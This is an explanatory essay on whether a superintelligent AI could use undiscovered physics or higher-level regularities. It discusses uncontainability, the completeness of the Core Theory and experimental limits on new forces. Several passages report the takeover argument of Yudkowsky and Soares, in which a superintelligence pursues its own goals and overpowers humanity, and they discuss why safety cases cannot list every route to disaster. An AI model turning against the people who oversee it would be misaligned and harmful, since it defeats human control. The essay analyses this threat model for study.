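# Can AI systems exploit unknown laws of nature? The limits of prediction about transformative technology

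## What it means to exploit an unknown law of nature

People who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether a very capable AI system could use undiscovered facts about nature to do things that nobody thought physically possible. They mostly disagree about superintelligence, a still-hypothetical system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The standard illustration of this idea is the air conditioner.

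*Strong uncontainability*, an article first published on Arbital and later moved to the discussion forum LessWrong, gives the example of asking a person of the 10th century how a person of the 20th might cool a house. The 10th-century person understands the problem and may have decent ideas, such as building where the weather is cooler or leading a stream through the living room, but will not think of air conditioning. Even the exact blueprint of an air conditioner would not help. Nobody in the 10th century knew how pressure and temperature are related, or that electricity could drive a compressor, and without those facts the drawing gives no reason to expect a cool house.

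### How an air conditioner moves heat

The missing facts are quite specific, and describing how an air conditioner works shows what they are. Penn State's *How Air Conditioners Work* stresses that an air conditioner moves heat from indoors to outdoors rather than making cold. It does this with a refrigerant, a fluid that circulates in a closed loop and changes from liquid to gas and back on every circuit.

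Indoors, a fan blows room air across a coil, the evaporator, that carries cold liquid refrigerant at low pressure. The refrigerant's boiling point is so low that the warmth of the room is enough to boil it. Molecules in a liquid attract one another and need energy to break free, which they take here from the room air. The gas then passes to the compressor, a pump that heats the gas by squeezing it. As the BCcampus textbook chapter *Mechanical Cooling* explains, the gas has to come out hotter than the outside air, because otherwise no heat would flow out of it. In the outdoor coil, the condenser, the gas gives up its heat and turns back into a liquid. It can do that on a hot day only because a fluid's boiling point rises with pressure. The liquid then goes through an expansion valve, a narrow opening beyond which the pressure drops sharply. Some of the liquid boils off, which chills the rest,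 and the cold mixture returns to the indoor coil.

If an air conditioner removes heat Q from a room and its compressor does work W, it releases Q + W outside. The ratio Q/W is usually between 2 and 5. At a ratio of 3, one kilowatt-hour of electricity removes three kilowatt-hours of heat from the room and releases four outside.

A 10th-century observer would have known that wet skin feels cold as it dries, but not that a liquid's boiling point changes with pressure, or that some substances boil at temperatures far colder than ice. Without those facts, the blueprint looks like a mistake, because the device is meant to cool a house but its main moving part heats something up.

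### Strong cognitive uncontainability

In *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the AI risk nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in our minds. The term does not refer to whether the agent can be locked up. A strong chess program is uncontainable in this sense for a novice opponent, but only on the board. The novice cannot foresee its moves but can still be quite sure that it will not knock the board over.

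Strong cognitive uncontainability adds a gap in knowledge. It is an agent's ability to use strategies that we would not expect to work even if somebody showed them to us, because they depend on facts we lack. Write K for everything we know, F for the missing facts and s for the strategy. Then the agent is strongly uncontainable if it has some s for which

P(s works | K) is low, while P(s works | K and F) is high.

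Chess has no such F. The novice knows all the rules and, with enough patience, could check that a winning line wins. The person with the blueprint, however patient, needs to learn some physics first. Once they have learned it, they will see why the machine works, so the definition does not imply that the strategy is permanently beyond human understanding. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open the further question of whether a superintelligence would have powers that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them used, roughly as nobody could explain an air conditioner to a chimpanzee.

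The property also varies with the domain. No agent, however intelligent, can surprise a competent tic-tac-toe player if all it can do is make moves in the game.

The article gives two general arguments for expecting strong uncontainability. The first concerns rich domains that people only partly understand, such as human psychology. Psychology is complicated and much of it is unmapped, and the ways people have found to exploit it have often been surprising, so more surprises probably remain. The second is an induction from history. The 10th century could not have contained the 20th, even though the same species lived in both, and the article questions why ours would be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

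The historical argument is weaker than it may seem. If brains were the same in both periods, the whole advantage of the 20th century came from knowledge that a great many people took a thousand years to accumulate, working with furnaces, pumps and thermometers. This shows how much difference the missing facts make, but not how quickly a cleverer mind could collect them.

People know some domains very well, which counts against both arguments. Chemists have measured the rules of chemistry with great precision and know how they arise from the behaviour of molecules, so the article concludes that even an arbitrarily smart agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. A lead atom has 82 protons in its nucleus and a gold atom has 79, and chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around nuclei without changing the number of protons.

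Chemistry rules out turning lead into gold by chemical reactions, but not by other means. Physicists have turned minute quantities of lead into gold by using particle accelerators to knock protons out of the nucleus. A chemist in 1850 who declared the result itself impossible would have been wrong because of nuclear physics, a field that did not yet exist. Knowledge of a domain therefore tells us the limits only of an agent that has to work within that domain.

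*Strong uncontainability* also cites the Fermi paradox as weak evidence against the most spectacular possibilities, such as travel faster than light. The paradox is that a universe so large and old shows no sign of other civilisations. If undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel, visitors could have reached us from much further away, and their absence would be harder to explain.

### Three meanings of "unknown law"

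An "unknown law of nature" can be any of three things, and evidence against one of them may leave the other two untouched.

An unknown law of nature can be a new fundamental law, one about the basic particles, fields and forces that does not follow from any deeper known law. In 1890 physicists knew about gravity and electromagnetism but not about the force that holds atomic nuclei together. A nuclear reactor runs on energy that this force stores. An engineer in 1890 who was given the plans for a reactor would have seen a stack of metal and graphite and had no reason to expect it to get hot.

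An unknown law of nature can also be a higher-level regularity, a stable pattern in materials, living things or minds that agrees with the fundamental laws but that nobody has derived from them. In 1986 two physicists at IBM, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, found a copper-oxide ceramic that loses all electrical resistance at a higher temperature than any superconductor then known. The ceramic obeys quantum mechanics, which had been complete enough to describe it for about sixty years, but nobody had used the theory to find it. Decades later, physicists were still arguing about why it superconducts.

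The "unknown law" can also be an unforeseen effect of known laws, one that nobody had worked out or put into a model. Air conditioners are an example. For much of the 20th century, nearly all of them used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as the refrigerant. When CFCs leak, they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. The chlorine from a single CFC molecule can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. This involves no new law of chemistry. Yudkowsky gives a similar example, a program that switches a computer's transistors so that they act as a radio transmitter. The physics of radio dates from the 19th century, but the effect would surprise a programmer who thinks of the computer only as ones and zeros.

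For the 10th century, the air conditioner falls under higher-level regularities, because its cooling cycle depends on how fluids behave under pressure, which is a fact about matter in bulk. The electric motor does depend on a fundamental law, that of electromagnetism, but a water wheel could drive the compressor instead. Physicists can now derive the behaviour of gases from the motion of their molecules, so today the cycle no longer counts as an unknown of any kind. The example is good evidence that undiscovered patterns in ordinary materials can be very useful to whoever finds them, but it is hardly evidence that there are new fundamental forces for a superintelligence to use. The person with the blueprint could not have told whether the machine relied on a new force, an unfamiliar property of a fluid or an overlooked consequence of familiar rules, because in each case the design would have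 looked as if it should not work.

### Exploiting and understanding

To exploit a regularity is to use it reliably for a purpose, with or without a theory that explains it. Brewers relied on yeast for thousands of years before anybody knew that it was alive. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* highlights a passage from the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in which an ancient blacksmith learns to build a refrigerator. A smith who followed the instructions carefully would have a working refrigerator without understanding thermodynamics.

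People also often understand a phenomenon without being able to exploit it. Physicists have a precise theory of gravitational waves, but nobody can make one strong enough to move a grain of sand.

AI developers are themselves in the brewer's situation. They train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, a little at a time, until its outputs are good, but they cannot explain in detail how those numbers produce the outputs. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) compares the process to growing a plant with water, soil and sunlight while knowing little about photosynthesis. An AI system could use some property of a material or a cell in the same way, by finding a procedure that works and repeating it. The system might then have no explanation to give people.

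Benefiting from an effect by accident is not the same as exploiting it. To rely on an effect, an agent needs a reason to expect it to happen again, which has to come from a theory or a record of trials. Trials take time and equipment, and a theory requires evidence unless the agent can derive the effect from what it already knows. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence is over how far great intelligence could reduce the time, equipment and evidence needed.

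### Why the question matters for catastrophic risk

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A natural way to build one is to list the routes by which the system could cause a disaster and to show that each is blocked or very unlikely. If the listed routes have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and u is the probability of disaster by some route that is not on the list, then

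P(disaster) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ + u.

Safety engineers can lower p, the probability of each failure on their list, without learning anything about u, the probability of a failure that isn't on it. For most machines this hardly matters, because experience with similar machines shows that u is small. Engineers have no such experience with a system that can use facts its makers don't know, and they can't complete the list however careful they are.

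CFCs show how this goes wrong in an ordinary industry. They replaced refrigerants that were in some cases poisonous, such as sulphur dioxide. CFCs did not burn at room temperature and were not obviously toxic, so they did well on the hazards that people knew to check, which did not include damage to the ozone layer. The stability that made them safe in a kitchen also let them survive long enough to reach the stratosphere. This ended fairly well because scientists noticed the damage and governments had time to act. Production in the United States stopped in 1995, according to the US Department of Energy's *Air Conditioning*. Other failures leave no time to respond. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler's review of the book of that name, gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which apparently crashed on arrival. Engineers can only approximate Martian conditions in their tests, and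 whatever they fail to anticipate can destroy the spacecraft on its single attempt.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology as possible sources of danger, along with "technologies we haven't yet concretely anticipated". Including that last category is honest, but nobody can design a safeguard against an unspecified technology. Undiscovered regularities can also be useful, as the physics in the blueprint was for cooling houses. Nielsen (2024) observes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that deeper understanding brings more power both to improve the world and to damage it.

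*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), the book by Yudkowsky and Soares that Adler reviewed, is the best-known recent statement of the worry. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will pursue its own goals and everyone will die. Their best guess, which Quirk quotes, is that it would use "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible". They compare humanity's position to that of the Aztecs facing guns. They do not claim to know which technology it would use, and they think it is easier to predict the outcome than how it would happen.

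Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion does not require unknown laws. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who largely agrees with them, writes in *Book Review* that a superintelligence would still get what it wants even if we keep lowering our assumptions about what it could invent. According to AI Frontiers, Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI about as clever as a moderately gifted human genius would defeat humanity, because it could copy itself, think faster and work without rest. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the book's companion website, they add that it does not matter how close a superintelligence's technology could get to the limits of physical possibility. So rejecting the air conditioner argument does not refute the book. The book's conclusion also requires an AI that turns against people, which the argument does not establish even if it is right.

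Sceptics raise several objections. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains of premises that the authors never fully explain. Kraus (2025) states an objection in the title *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Quirk grants that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less sure that an AI would come up with radically new options for itself, since this takes a leap of creativity that the book does not show AI to have. A reader's comment on the newsletter Understanding AI goes further and accuses Yudkowsky of overstating what intelligence achieves by itself. This view is compatible with expecting superintelligence soon, because a mind may learn far faster than any human and still not know what it has had no way of finding out. Other sceptics argue that experiments have already settled the physical laws that govern the matter around us, which would leave a superintelligence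 no new forces to work with in everyday life.

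## How complete the known laws of physics are

The physicist Sean Carroll has given the most detailed argument that no undiscovered force or particle plays any part in everyday life. In a 2010 blog post, *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood*, he wrote that electrons, protons and neutrons, interacting through gravity, electromagnetism and the nuclear forces, account for everything people can see without telescopes or particle accelerators. *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (Carroll, 2021) presents a formal version of this argument, based on the Core Theory. This theory combines the Standard Model, which covers all the known particles and every known force except gravity, with the weak-gravity form of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Carroll concludes that the Core Theory is accurate and complete in the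 everyday regime, meaning the energies, distances and gravitational strengths of ordinary life, chemistry, biology and most technology.

This claim covers only the fundamental laws. In *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Really Are Completely Understood*, Carroll compares knowing them to knowing the rules of chess, which does not make anyone a grandmaster. High-temperature superconductors, for example, are still not fully explained, but hardly any physicists expect the explanation to involve a new particle. So even if Carroll is right, many regularities in chemistry, biology and the mind may remain undiscovered.

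Carroll assumes that the laws underlying everyday life take the form of an effective field theory. The Core Theory is one such theory, and it agrees with every measurement in the everyday regime. It could still be wrong there in two ways: the known fields might behave differently from what physicists think, or there might be extra fields. Carroll argues that theory and experiment together rule out both, at least for effects large enough to matter.

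### Effective field theories

A quantum field theory describes the world as fields that fill space, and treats particles as ripples in those fields. An effective field theory is a version that ignores details below a certain size. Similarly, engineers designing a water pipe use the measured density and viscosity of water and ignore its molecules. In quantum physics, probing finer detail takes more energy, so physicists express the size limit of an effective theory as an energy, Λ, called the cutoff.

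The physicist Kenneth Wilson worked out in the 1970s what happens to the physics above the cutoff. Some of it goes into quantities that experimenters measure anyway, such as the masses and charges of particles. The rest appears as a series of small corrections. For a process with energy E per particle, they change the result by roughly

c₁(E/Λ) + c₂(E/Λ)² + …

where physicists expect the numbers c₁, c₂ and so on to be somewhere near one. Colliders have tested the Core Theory up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts (eV) per particle. An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from a one-volt battery, and chemical reactions involve a few of them per particle. For a reaction at 10 eV, E/Λ is one part in ten billion. Carroll draws the everyday regime generously, up to 10⁹ eV, which takes in the nuclear reactions inside the Sun, and even at that energy the first correction would be about one per cent.

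Newton's law of gravity has no built-in scale of this kind. Nobody could have told from the inverse-square law alone whether it would fail in strong gravity, in very weak gravity, at high speeds or for antimatter. Effective field theories do have such a scale. Enrico Fermi's theory of radioactive decay, from the 1930s, gives probabilities greater than one at energies of several hundred billion eV. Physicists therefore knew that something new had to appear at or below those energies, and in 1983 they found the W boson, a particle with a mass equivalent to 80 billion eV.

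The premise that low-energy physics must take this form rests on what the physicist Steven Weinberg called a folk theorem. If quantum mechanics and special relativity hold, distant experiments do not affect each other, and the world at low energies consists of particle-like things, then low-energy physics should look like a quantum field theory, whatever the underlying theory is. Nobody has proved this rigorously, and it does not cover black holes. The expectation that the c's are near one has a mixed record, since the same style of reasoning gives a value for the energy of empty space that is far too large. But Carroll's argument would be in doubt only if one of the c's were enormous, and experiments directly limit how large they can be.

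### Why a new particle should already have appeared

The corrections above do not cover an extra field that is present at low energies but has escaped notice. Carroll addresses this possibility using crossing symmetry, a property of quantum field theories. Suppose that an unknown particle X can collide with an electron and deflect it. Crossing symmetry implies that the formula for that collision also gives the rate at which an electron and its antiparticle annihilate and produce an X and an anti-X. If X affects ordinary matter noticeably, colliders with enough energy must therefore produce it at a rate physicists can calculate.

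Physicists would have found a particle with electric charge long ago, so X would have no charge and would leave no track in a detector. Physicists can still count the kinds of invisible particle by measuring how long Z bosons last. These are heavy particles that decay almost at once, and the Large Electron-Positron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, made millions of them. Each additional kind of particle that a Z can decay into shortens its life by a known amount. The measured lifetime corresponds to 2.984 kinds of invisible particle, with an uncertainty of 0.008, and the three known types of neutrino account for all of them. Carroll infers that no unknown particle lighter than about 4×10¹⁰ eV interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Even neutrinos have almost no effect on us, since about 10²¹ of them pass through a person in a lifetime and roughly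 one hits an atom.

Particles too heavy for colliders to make could still be left over from the early universe. Their combined mass cannot exceed that of dark matter, the unseen substance whose gravity holds galaxies together. Near the Earth, this limits them to about three per litre if each has a mass of 10¹¹ eV, and fewer if they are heavier, compared with more than 10²² molecules in a litre of air.

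### The largest fifth force that experiments allow

Colliders could also miss a particle that interacts extremely weakly with each atom but is light enough for the pulls of many atoms to add up. Gravity works like this. Nobody has ever detected a graviton, the particle that should carry it, yet the atoms of the Earth together hold us to the ground. Physicists write a possible fifth force as a correction to the gravitational energy of two masses m₁ and m₂ a distance r apart:

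V(r) = −(G·m₁·m₂/r)(1 + α·e^(−r/λ))

Here G is Newton's constant, α is the strength of the new force relative to gravity, and λ is its range, beyond which it fades quickly. The new part of the force is then

F = α(G·m₁·m₂/r²)(1 + r/λ)e^(−r/λ).

The best way to look for a fifth force at small distances is still the torsion balance, an object hung from a fibre that twists under very slight forces. Lee, Adelberger and colleagues (2020), in *New Test of the Gravitational 1/r² Law*, hung a platinum disc a few centimetres wide from a fibre and rotated a second disc close to it, at gaps from 3 millimetres down to 52 micrometres. Both discs had regular patterns of holes, so the gravity of the moving disc twisted the hanging one back and forth at known frequencies. A metal foil stretched between them blocked electric forces. Newton's law fitted the twists very well, and adding a fifth force did not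 improve the fit significantly at any of the 66 ranges they tried. Any new force as strong as gravity (α = 1) must have a range below 38.6 micrometres.

Suppose such a force exists right at this limit. Two specks of one nanogram each, about the mass of a human cell, have their centres 38.6 micrometres apart. Gravity pulls them together with a force of 4.5×10⁻²⁶ newtons, and the fifth force adds 3.3×10⁻²⁶ newtons. If each speck carried one extra electron, the electric force between them would be 1.5×10⁻¹⁹ newtons, nearly five million times the fifth force.

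The limits are tighter at longer ranges. *Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law* (Murata, Fujiie and Suzuki, 2026) reviewed experiments at every scale and found that α must be below 10⁻⁴ at centimetre distances. Between two one-gram weights a centimetre apart, that allows a new force of at most about 5×10⁻¹⁷ newtons, a two-hundredth of a bacterium's weight.

At shorter ranges, laboratory experiments allow a much larger α, because the test masses have to be tiny and stray electric forces are hard to keep out. *Leading bounds on micro- to picometer fifth forces from neutron star cooling* (Fiorillo, Lella and colleagues, 2025) derives tighter limits from five neutron stars, the collapsed cores of dead stars, that are hundreds of thousands of years old. If collisions inside them produced a new light particle, the particles would escape and carry off heat, and the stars would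 be colder than they are. For ranges between about a micrometre and a few nanometres, this keeps α below 4×10¹⁰, or forty billion times the strength of gravity. The electric repulsion between two protons is about 10³⁶ times their gravitational attraction, so the new force would be weaker than the electric one by a factor of more than 10²⁵. The limit assumes a particular type of particle that interacts with protons and neutrons, and the nuclear physics is uncertain by a factor of a few, which hardly affects the comparison with the electric force.

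### Earlier claims that physics was nearly finished

Physicists have wrongly thought before that their field was nearly complete. The astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote in 1888 that astronomy seemed to be approaching the limits of what people could know. In 1894, the physicist Albert Michelson said that most of the great underlying principles had probably been established, and quoted a colleague's view that future discoveries would lie in the sixth decimal place. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays the following year. According to a well-known story, the Munich professor Philipp von Jolly advised the young Max Planck in 1874 not to study physics, because almost everything in it had been discovered. Planck later started quantum theory. Science 2.0's *Why Physicists Are Smug* reports that many of Carroll's readers thought he was repeating von Jolly's mistake.

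The computer scientist Lance Fortnow made the same objection in *Physics of Everday Life* (Computational Complexity, 2019). He writes that the ancient Greeks probably believed they understood the physics of everyday life, and so did physicists after Newton. His own everyday life includes satellite navigation, which has to correct for relativity, and he would gladly use a teleporter if further discoveries in physics made one possible.

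Carroll had already answered the historical part of this objection in 2010. In 1900 anybody could have named an everyday fact that contradicted the physics of the time or lay beyond it, such as the Sun shining or tables being solid. Carroll asks critics to name one such fact today, and says there are none. The phenomena that require new physics, such as dark matter and the Big Bang, are all remote from ordinary experience. This is a good answer to the examples of Michelson and von Jolly, who underestimated unexplained facts that were in plain view. The Greeks and the Newtonians also had no theory that came with an estimate of where it would fail.

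This argument is a weaker answer to Fortnow's point about navigation. Relativity makes the clocks on navigation satellites gain about 38 millionths of a second a day, which no engineer in 1900 could have noticed or had reason to care about. The effect began to matter in everyday life once people built accurate enough clocks. An effect too weak to move anything can still be useful to someone with a sensitive enough instrument.

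A reader raises a related problem in a comment on *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Knowledge*, a post on Carroll's blog Preposterous Universe. The reader imagines scientists who take chemistry to be fundamental and have never heard of quantum mechanics. They cannot fully explain photosynthesis, and they assume this is because it is complicated. Nobody today can calculate the behaviour of a living cell from the Core Theory either, so a small deviation from the theory inside a cell could go unnoticed. Carroll's position therefore depends on electrons in a cell obeying the same equations as electrons in a collider.

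### Philosophical objections

Carroll calls this the reductionist step, and some physicists and philosophers dispute it. The physicist Don Page writes in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020) that there is virtually no direct evidence on whether the Core Theory fully describes the physics of conscious beings. Experimenters have indeed tested platinum discs and proton beams far more precisely than brains. Carroll concedes that if forces could depend on how particles are arranged, the same electrons and protons might produce a force in a brain but not in a cantaloupe. He knows of no careful study of the idea and sees little reason to pursue it. Nothing brains are known to do conflicts with the Core Theory, and brains are complicated enough to explain why so much about them is still mysterious.

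Adlam (2024), in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, questions reductionism, the belief held by most scientists that what happens at small scales entirely determines what happens at large ones. Adlam argues that the mathematics linking different scales in quantum field theory mostly works in both directions, so it does not require this belief, and constraints at large scales might shape what happens at small ones. She presents this as a possibility worth investigating and does not claim to have shown that reductionism fails. Ellis (2020), in *The Causal Closure of Physics in Real World Contexts*, goes further, arguing that microscopic physics is causally incomplete because it cannot by itself lead to properties of solids such as electrical conductivity. If Ellis is right, we can infer less from the laws about particles about what large objects can do, but it would not follow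 that there are extra forces for anyone to use.

Other critics doubt that physicists can determine an effective theory's domain of validity from the theory alone. Physicists use the Core Theory without knowing the deeper theory beneath it. *Spacetime emergence* (2024) draws attention to this habit of talking about a theory's "regime" without an underlying theory to justify it. Carroll defines the domain by energy, which makes sense if the deeper theory also separates phenomena by energy. If it separates them in some other way, new effects could appear at low energies in circumstances nobody has thought to test.

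The claim that unknown high-energy physics fades away at low energies rests on calculations in which physicists rescale the strengths of interactions by powers of the cutoff. This turns the strengths into pure numbers and makes the equations easier to handle. In *A Problem of Scale* (2025), the philosopher Laura Ruetsche asks whether a step taken for convenience can support conclusions about the world. Her *Renormalization Group Realism* (2022) addresses the old argument that since most successful theories of the past turned out to be false, ours probably will too. Effective field theorists reply that their low-energy results will survive any change in the deeper theory. Ruetsche argues that this only shifts the doubt to the space of possible theories the calculation covers, which may not include the true one. *Challenges to Effective Realism*, a thesis that defends the effective field theorists,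 replies in part by appealing to the scientific evidence.

Ruetsche's criticism weakens the claim that the Core Theory will hold in untested conditions more than it weakens the measurements. Even if the folk theorem failed, the measured temperatures of neutron stars and the measured count of invisible particles, 2.984, would stay the same. A new force would have to go undetected in every material and arrangement that physicists have tried, yet have a strong effect in some other one. That is logically possible, but the situation was very different in 1894, when a photographic plate left near a uranium salt would have been enough to reveal new physics.

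### Apparatus outside the everyday regime

Carroll's regime describes the conditions people normally live in, but a superintelligence would not have to stay within them. Another of Carroll's readers writes that tomorrow's everyday life may include devices that connect exotic phenomena to familiar ones. Nuclear reactors, for example, connected everyday life to phenomena that were outside it in 1890.

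Carroll doubts that it will happen again. In his view, the last advance in fundamental physics to be used in technology was arguably the discovery of the pion, a short-lived particle, in 1947. Later inventions, including quantum computers, use particles and forces that physicists already knew. Nuclear technology had two advantages that may not recur. Uranium can be mined, and a free neutron lasts about 15 minutes, long enough to reach another nucleus. The heavy particles that accelerators might still find decay within zeptoseconds, and in one zeptosecond light travels less than a hundredth of the width of an atom.

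Particles that interact weakly can still be useful. In 2012 physicists at Fermilab, near Chicago, used a beam of neutrinos to send the word "neutrino" through 240 metres of rock. They needed a large accelerator and a detector weighing many tonnes, and sent only about one bit every ten seconds. A superintelligence could presumably do better. A message that passed straight through the Earth would surprise anyone who had never heard of neutrinos, but it would be a much smaller advance than a new source of power.

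A more serious exception would be a particle that is very hard to make but stable once made. Some proposed extensions of the Standard Model include magnetic monopoles, particles with a single magnetic pole and a mass of perhaps 10²⁵ eV. In the 1980s Valery Rubakov and Curtis Callan calculated that such a monopole would make protons decay on contact and would not be used up in the process. A few monopoles could then turn ordinary matter into energy, releasing over a hundred times as much per kilogram as nuclear fusion. Nobody has found one, and no accelerator could come close to making one. But the claim that such a particle is too heavy to matter in everyday life assumes that nobody has made one, so Carroll's argument is weaker when applied to an agent that could.

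Physicists still lack an established theory of quantum gravity, but its effects probably become strong only at around 10²⁸ eV per particle, roughly a thousand trillion times the energy of a collision in the Large Hadron Collider. A ring using that collider's magnets would have to be more than 2,000 light years around to reach this energy. Someone might find a far more compact method, but it would have to improve on existing ones by an enormous factor.

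Dark matter is all around us, and nobody knows what it consists of. Its low density limits what anyone could get from it. By Carroll's figure for its density in the solar system, the volume of the Earth contains about half a kilogram. The Earth moves through it at about 230 kilometres a second, so a collector that caught all the dark matter in its path and converted all of its mass into energy would yield about 11 watts per square metre, compared with over 1,300 from sunlight above the atmosphere. Dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, is even less dense. By the density that Lee and colleagues quote, a cubic kilometre of space holds about 0.6 joules of it, less than it takes to lift an apple one metre.

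### Limits that apply to any agent

If the known laws hold, they also restrict what a superintelligence could do with known forces. It could not create energy, and it could not send a signal faster than light. A message sent along the Earth's surface between two parts of it on opposite sides of the planet would take at least a fifteenth of a second to arrive.

The second law of thermodynamics limits Q/W, the heat an air conditioner removes per unit of work. For a room at temperature T₁ and outside air at T₂, both measured from absolute zero, the maximum is T₁/(T₂ − T₁). On a 35°C day, with the room at 25°C, it is about 30. Real machines achieve far less, so better designs could improve on them considerably, but no design can reach 40.

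The laws of physics also limit computation. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 3×10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Present computers use thousands of times more than this, and computers that avoid erasing information could in principle use less. Limits like these rule out perpetual motion and infinitely fast thought, but they are far too loose to rule out most of what people worry a superintelligence might do.

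### Faster-than-light travel and the Fermi paradox

Faster-than-light travel is the example for which there is some evidence from outside physics. Under relativity, nothing can overtake light locally, and a signal that did could arrive before it was sent, according to some observers. General relativity allows space to bend into shortcuts or moving bubbles, as the physicist Miguel Alcubierre showed for a "warp drive" in 1994. But his design needs negative energy in quantities nobody knows how to produce. A theory of quantum gravity might settle whether any such scheme could work.

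The absence of alien visitors is evidence against an easy scheme for faster-than-light travel. The strength of this evidence depends on n, the number of civilisations that we should expect to have reached us by now if none can travel faster than light. If ships could go k times as fast, visitors could come from a volume of space k³ times as large. If civilisations arise independently of one another, the probability of seeing no visitors is about e^(−n) without faster-than-light travel and e^(−n·k³) with it.

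If k is 10 and n is 0.01, the probability of an empty sky falls from 99% to about 0.005%, so the absence of visitors is strong evidence against such ships. With the same k and an n of one in a million, the probability falls only from nearly 100% to 99.9%, so the absence of visitors is almost no evidence. Nobody knows n to within many powers of ten. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argued in 2018 that, given how uncertain the origin of life is, there is a substantial chance we are alone in the observable universe. Visitors might also have come and left no trace, or had no interest in coming. The absence of visitors is therefore evidence against easy faster-than-light travel, but nobody can calculate how strong it is.

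It also applies only to technologies whose effects would be visible from very far away. A civilisation in the Andromeda galaxy could be cooling its houses using a property of ordinary matter that we haven't discovered, and our astronomers would see no sign of it.

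## Undiscovered regularities in chemistry, biology and the mind

If the Core Theory is complete in the everyday regime, it already covers everything that happens inside a piece of ceramic or a human brain, but it has been little help in predicting what either will do. Physicists have had the basic equations for ordinary matter since the late 1920s, yet most of what people have since learned about materials, drugs and cells came from laboratories and clinics, and the equations often explained a result only after it was found.

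### Why the laws do not give the consequences

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson fully accepted reductionism, the view that everything obeys the same fundamental laws. Scientists often confuse this with what he called the constructionist hypothesis, that someone who knew those laws could use them to reconstruct the universe. He thought this hypothesis was false because large collections of particles behave in ways that nobody would guess from studying a few. Chemistry obeys the laws of physics, and psychology those of physiology, but each science needs concepts that are missing from the one below it.

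His simplest example is ammonia, which chemists draw as a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogens at the base. The two sides of the base are equivalent under the laws of quantum mechanics, and the nitrogen passes through it and back about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, a similar molecule twice as heavy, flips in the same way at a tenth of that rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never flips. Living things make sugars of only one handedness, although the mirror images are equivalent under the laws for all practical purposes. Physicists say symmetry is broken when a large system settles into one of several states that are equivalent under the laws. The system can then have properties that no single particle has, such as the rigidity of a crystal.

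Superconductivity in very cold metals is a harder case. Anderson notes that physicists knew all the fundamental laws needed to explain it 30 years before anyone succeeded. That delay reflects the abilities of human theorists, and a superintelligence might have needed much less time.

In 1962, five years after the explanation appeared, Brian Josephson, a 22-year-old student, calculated that a current should flow between two superconductors through a thin layer of insulation, even with no voltage. Experimenters confirmed this within a year, and the effect is now the basis of extremely sensitive magnetic detectors and many quantum computers. Josephson found this useful and very surprising effect by calculation, but the theory he started from rested on decades of experiments with cold metals.

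Laughlin and Pines (2000), in *The Theory of Everything*, take a stronger position than Anderson's. They point out that many states of matter have properties that hardly depend on the underlying equations. Every crystal carries sound, for example, whatever its atoms are, so a physicist who measures the sound learns little about the atoms. They call such states protectorates and argue that someone who had the exact equations for a material, but could not do experiments, could not work out the rules that govern it. Sean Carroll, replying to Laughlin on Preposterous Universe, finds the contrast between emergence and reductionism interesting but thinks people make too much of it. Josephson's calculation suggests that the lack of experiments is less of an obstacle to someone who already knows related materials well.

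### The size of an exact description

The practical difficulty is easy to calculate. Take particles that each have two possible states, such as electrons whose spin points up or down. To describe two of them exactly, quantum mechanics needs a number for each combination:

ψ = c₁|↑↑⟩ + c₂|↑↓⟩ + c₃|↓↑⟩ + c₄|↓↓⟩

Each extra particle doubles the list, so n particles need 2ⁿ numbers. Thirty particles need about a billion, which fit on a laptop. Fifty need about 10¹⁵, which take up about 18 million gigabytes. Three hundred need about 2×10⁹⁰, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. If each of those atoms stored one number, they would run out at 266 particles, far fewer than the roughly 10¹⁸ atoms in a grain of table salt.

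Real electrons also move around, so describing them takes even more numbers. If one particle takes N numbers, k particles take Nᵏ, and Laughlin and Pines put the limit for accurate solutions at about ten particles. Their claim that no computer will ever exceed this limit is too strong, because a quantum computer stores the state in particles, and 300 reliable quantum bits could hold a state too large to list in any ordinary memory. Each measurement would reveal only 300 ones and zeros, but a chemist who wants a single quantity, such as the energy of a molecule, may not need much more than that.

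The complete description has size 2ⁿ, but few questions require it. Engineers calculate the pressure in a gas cylinder without listing its molecules. Chemists use a similar shortcut for electrons, called density functional theory. It replaces the complete description with the density of electrons at each point in space, which depends on only three coordinates however many electrons there are. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that this density is enough, in principle, to determine the lowest energy of a material. Nobody knows the exact formula for calculating the energy from the density, so chemists use approximate ones, which work well for most materials but badly for some.

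Approximations of this general kind have explained the sizes of atoms, the strength of chemical bonds and why glass is transparent. Laughlin and Pines object that people tune them to fit experiments, so they are least reliable where data are scarce and the behaviour has no precedent. An undiscovered regularity would occur under those conditions.

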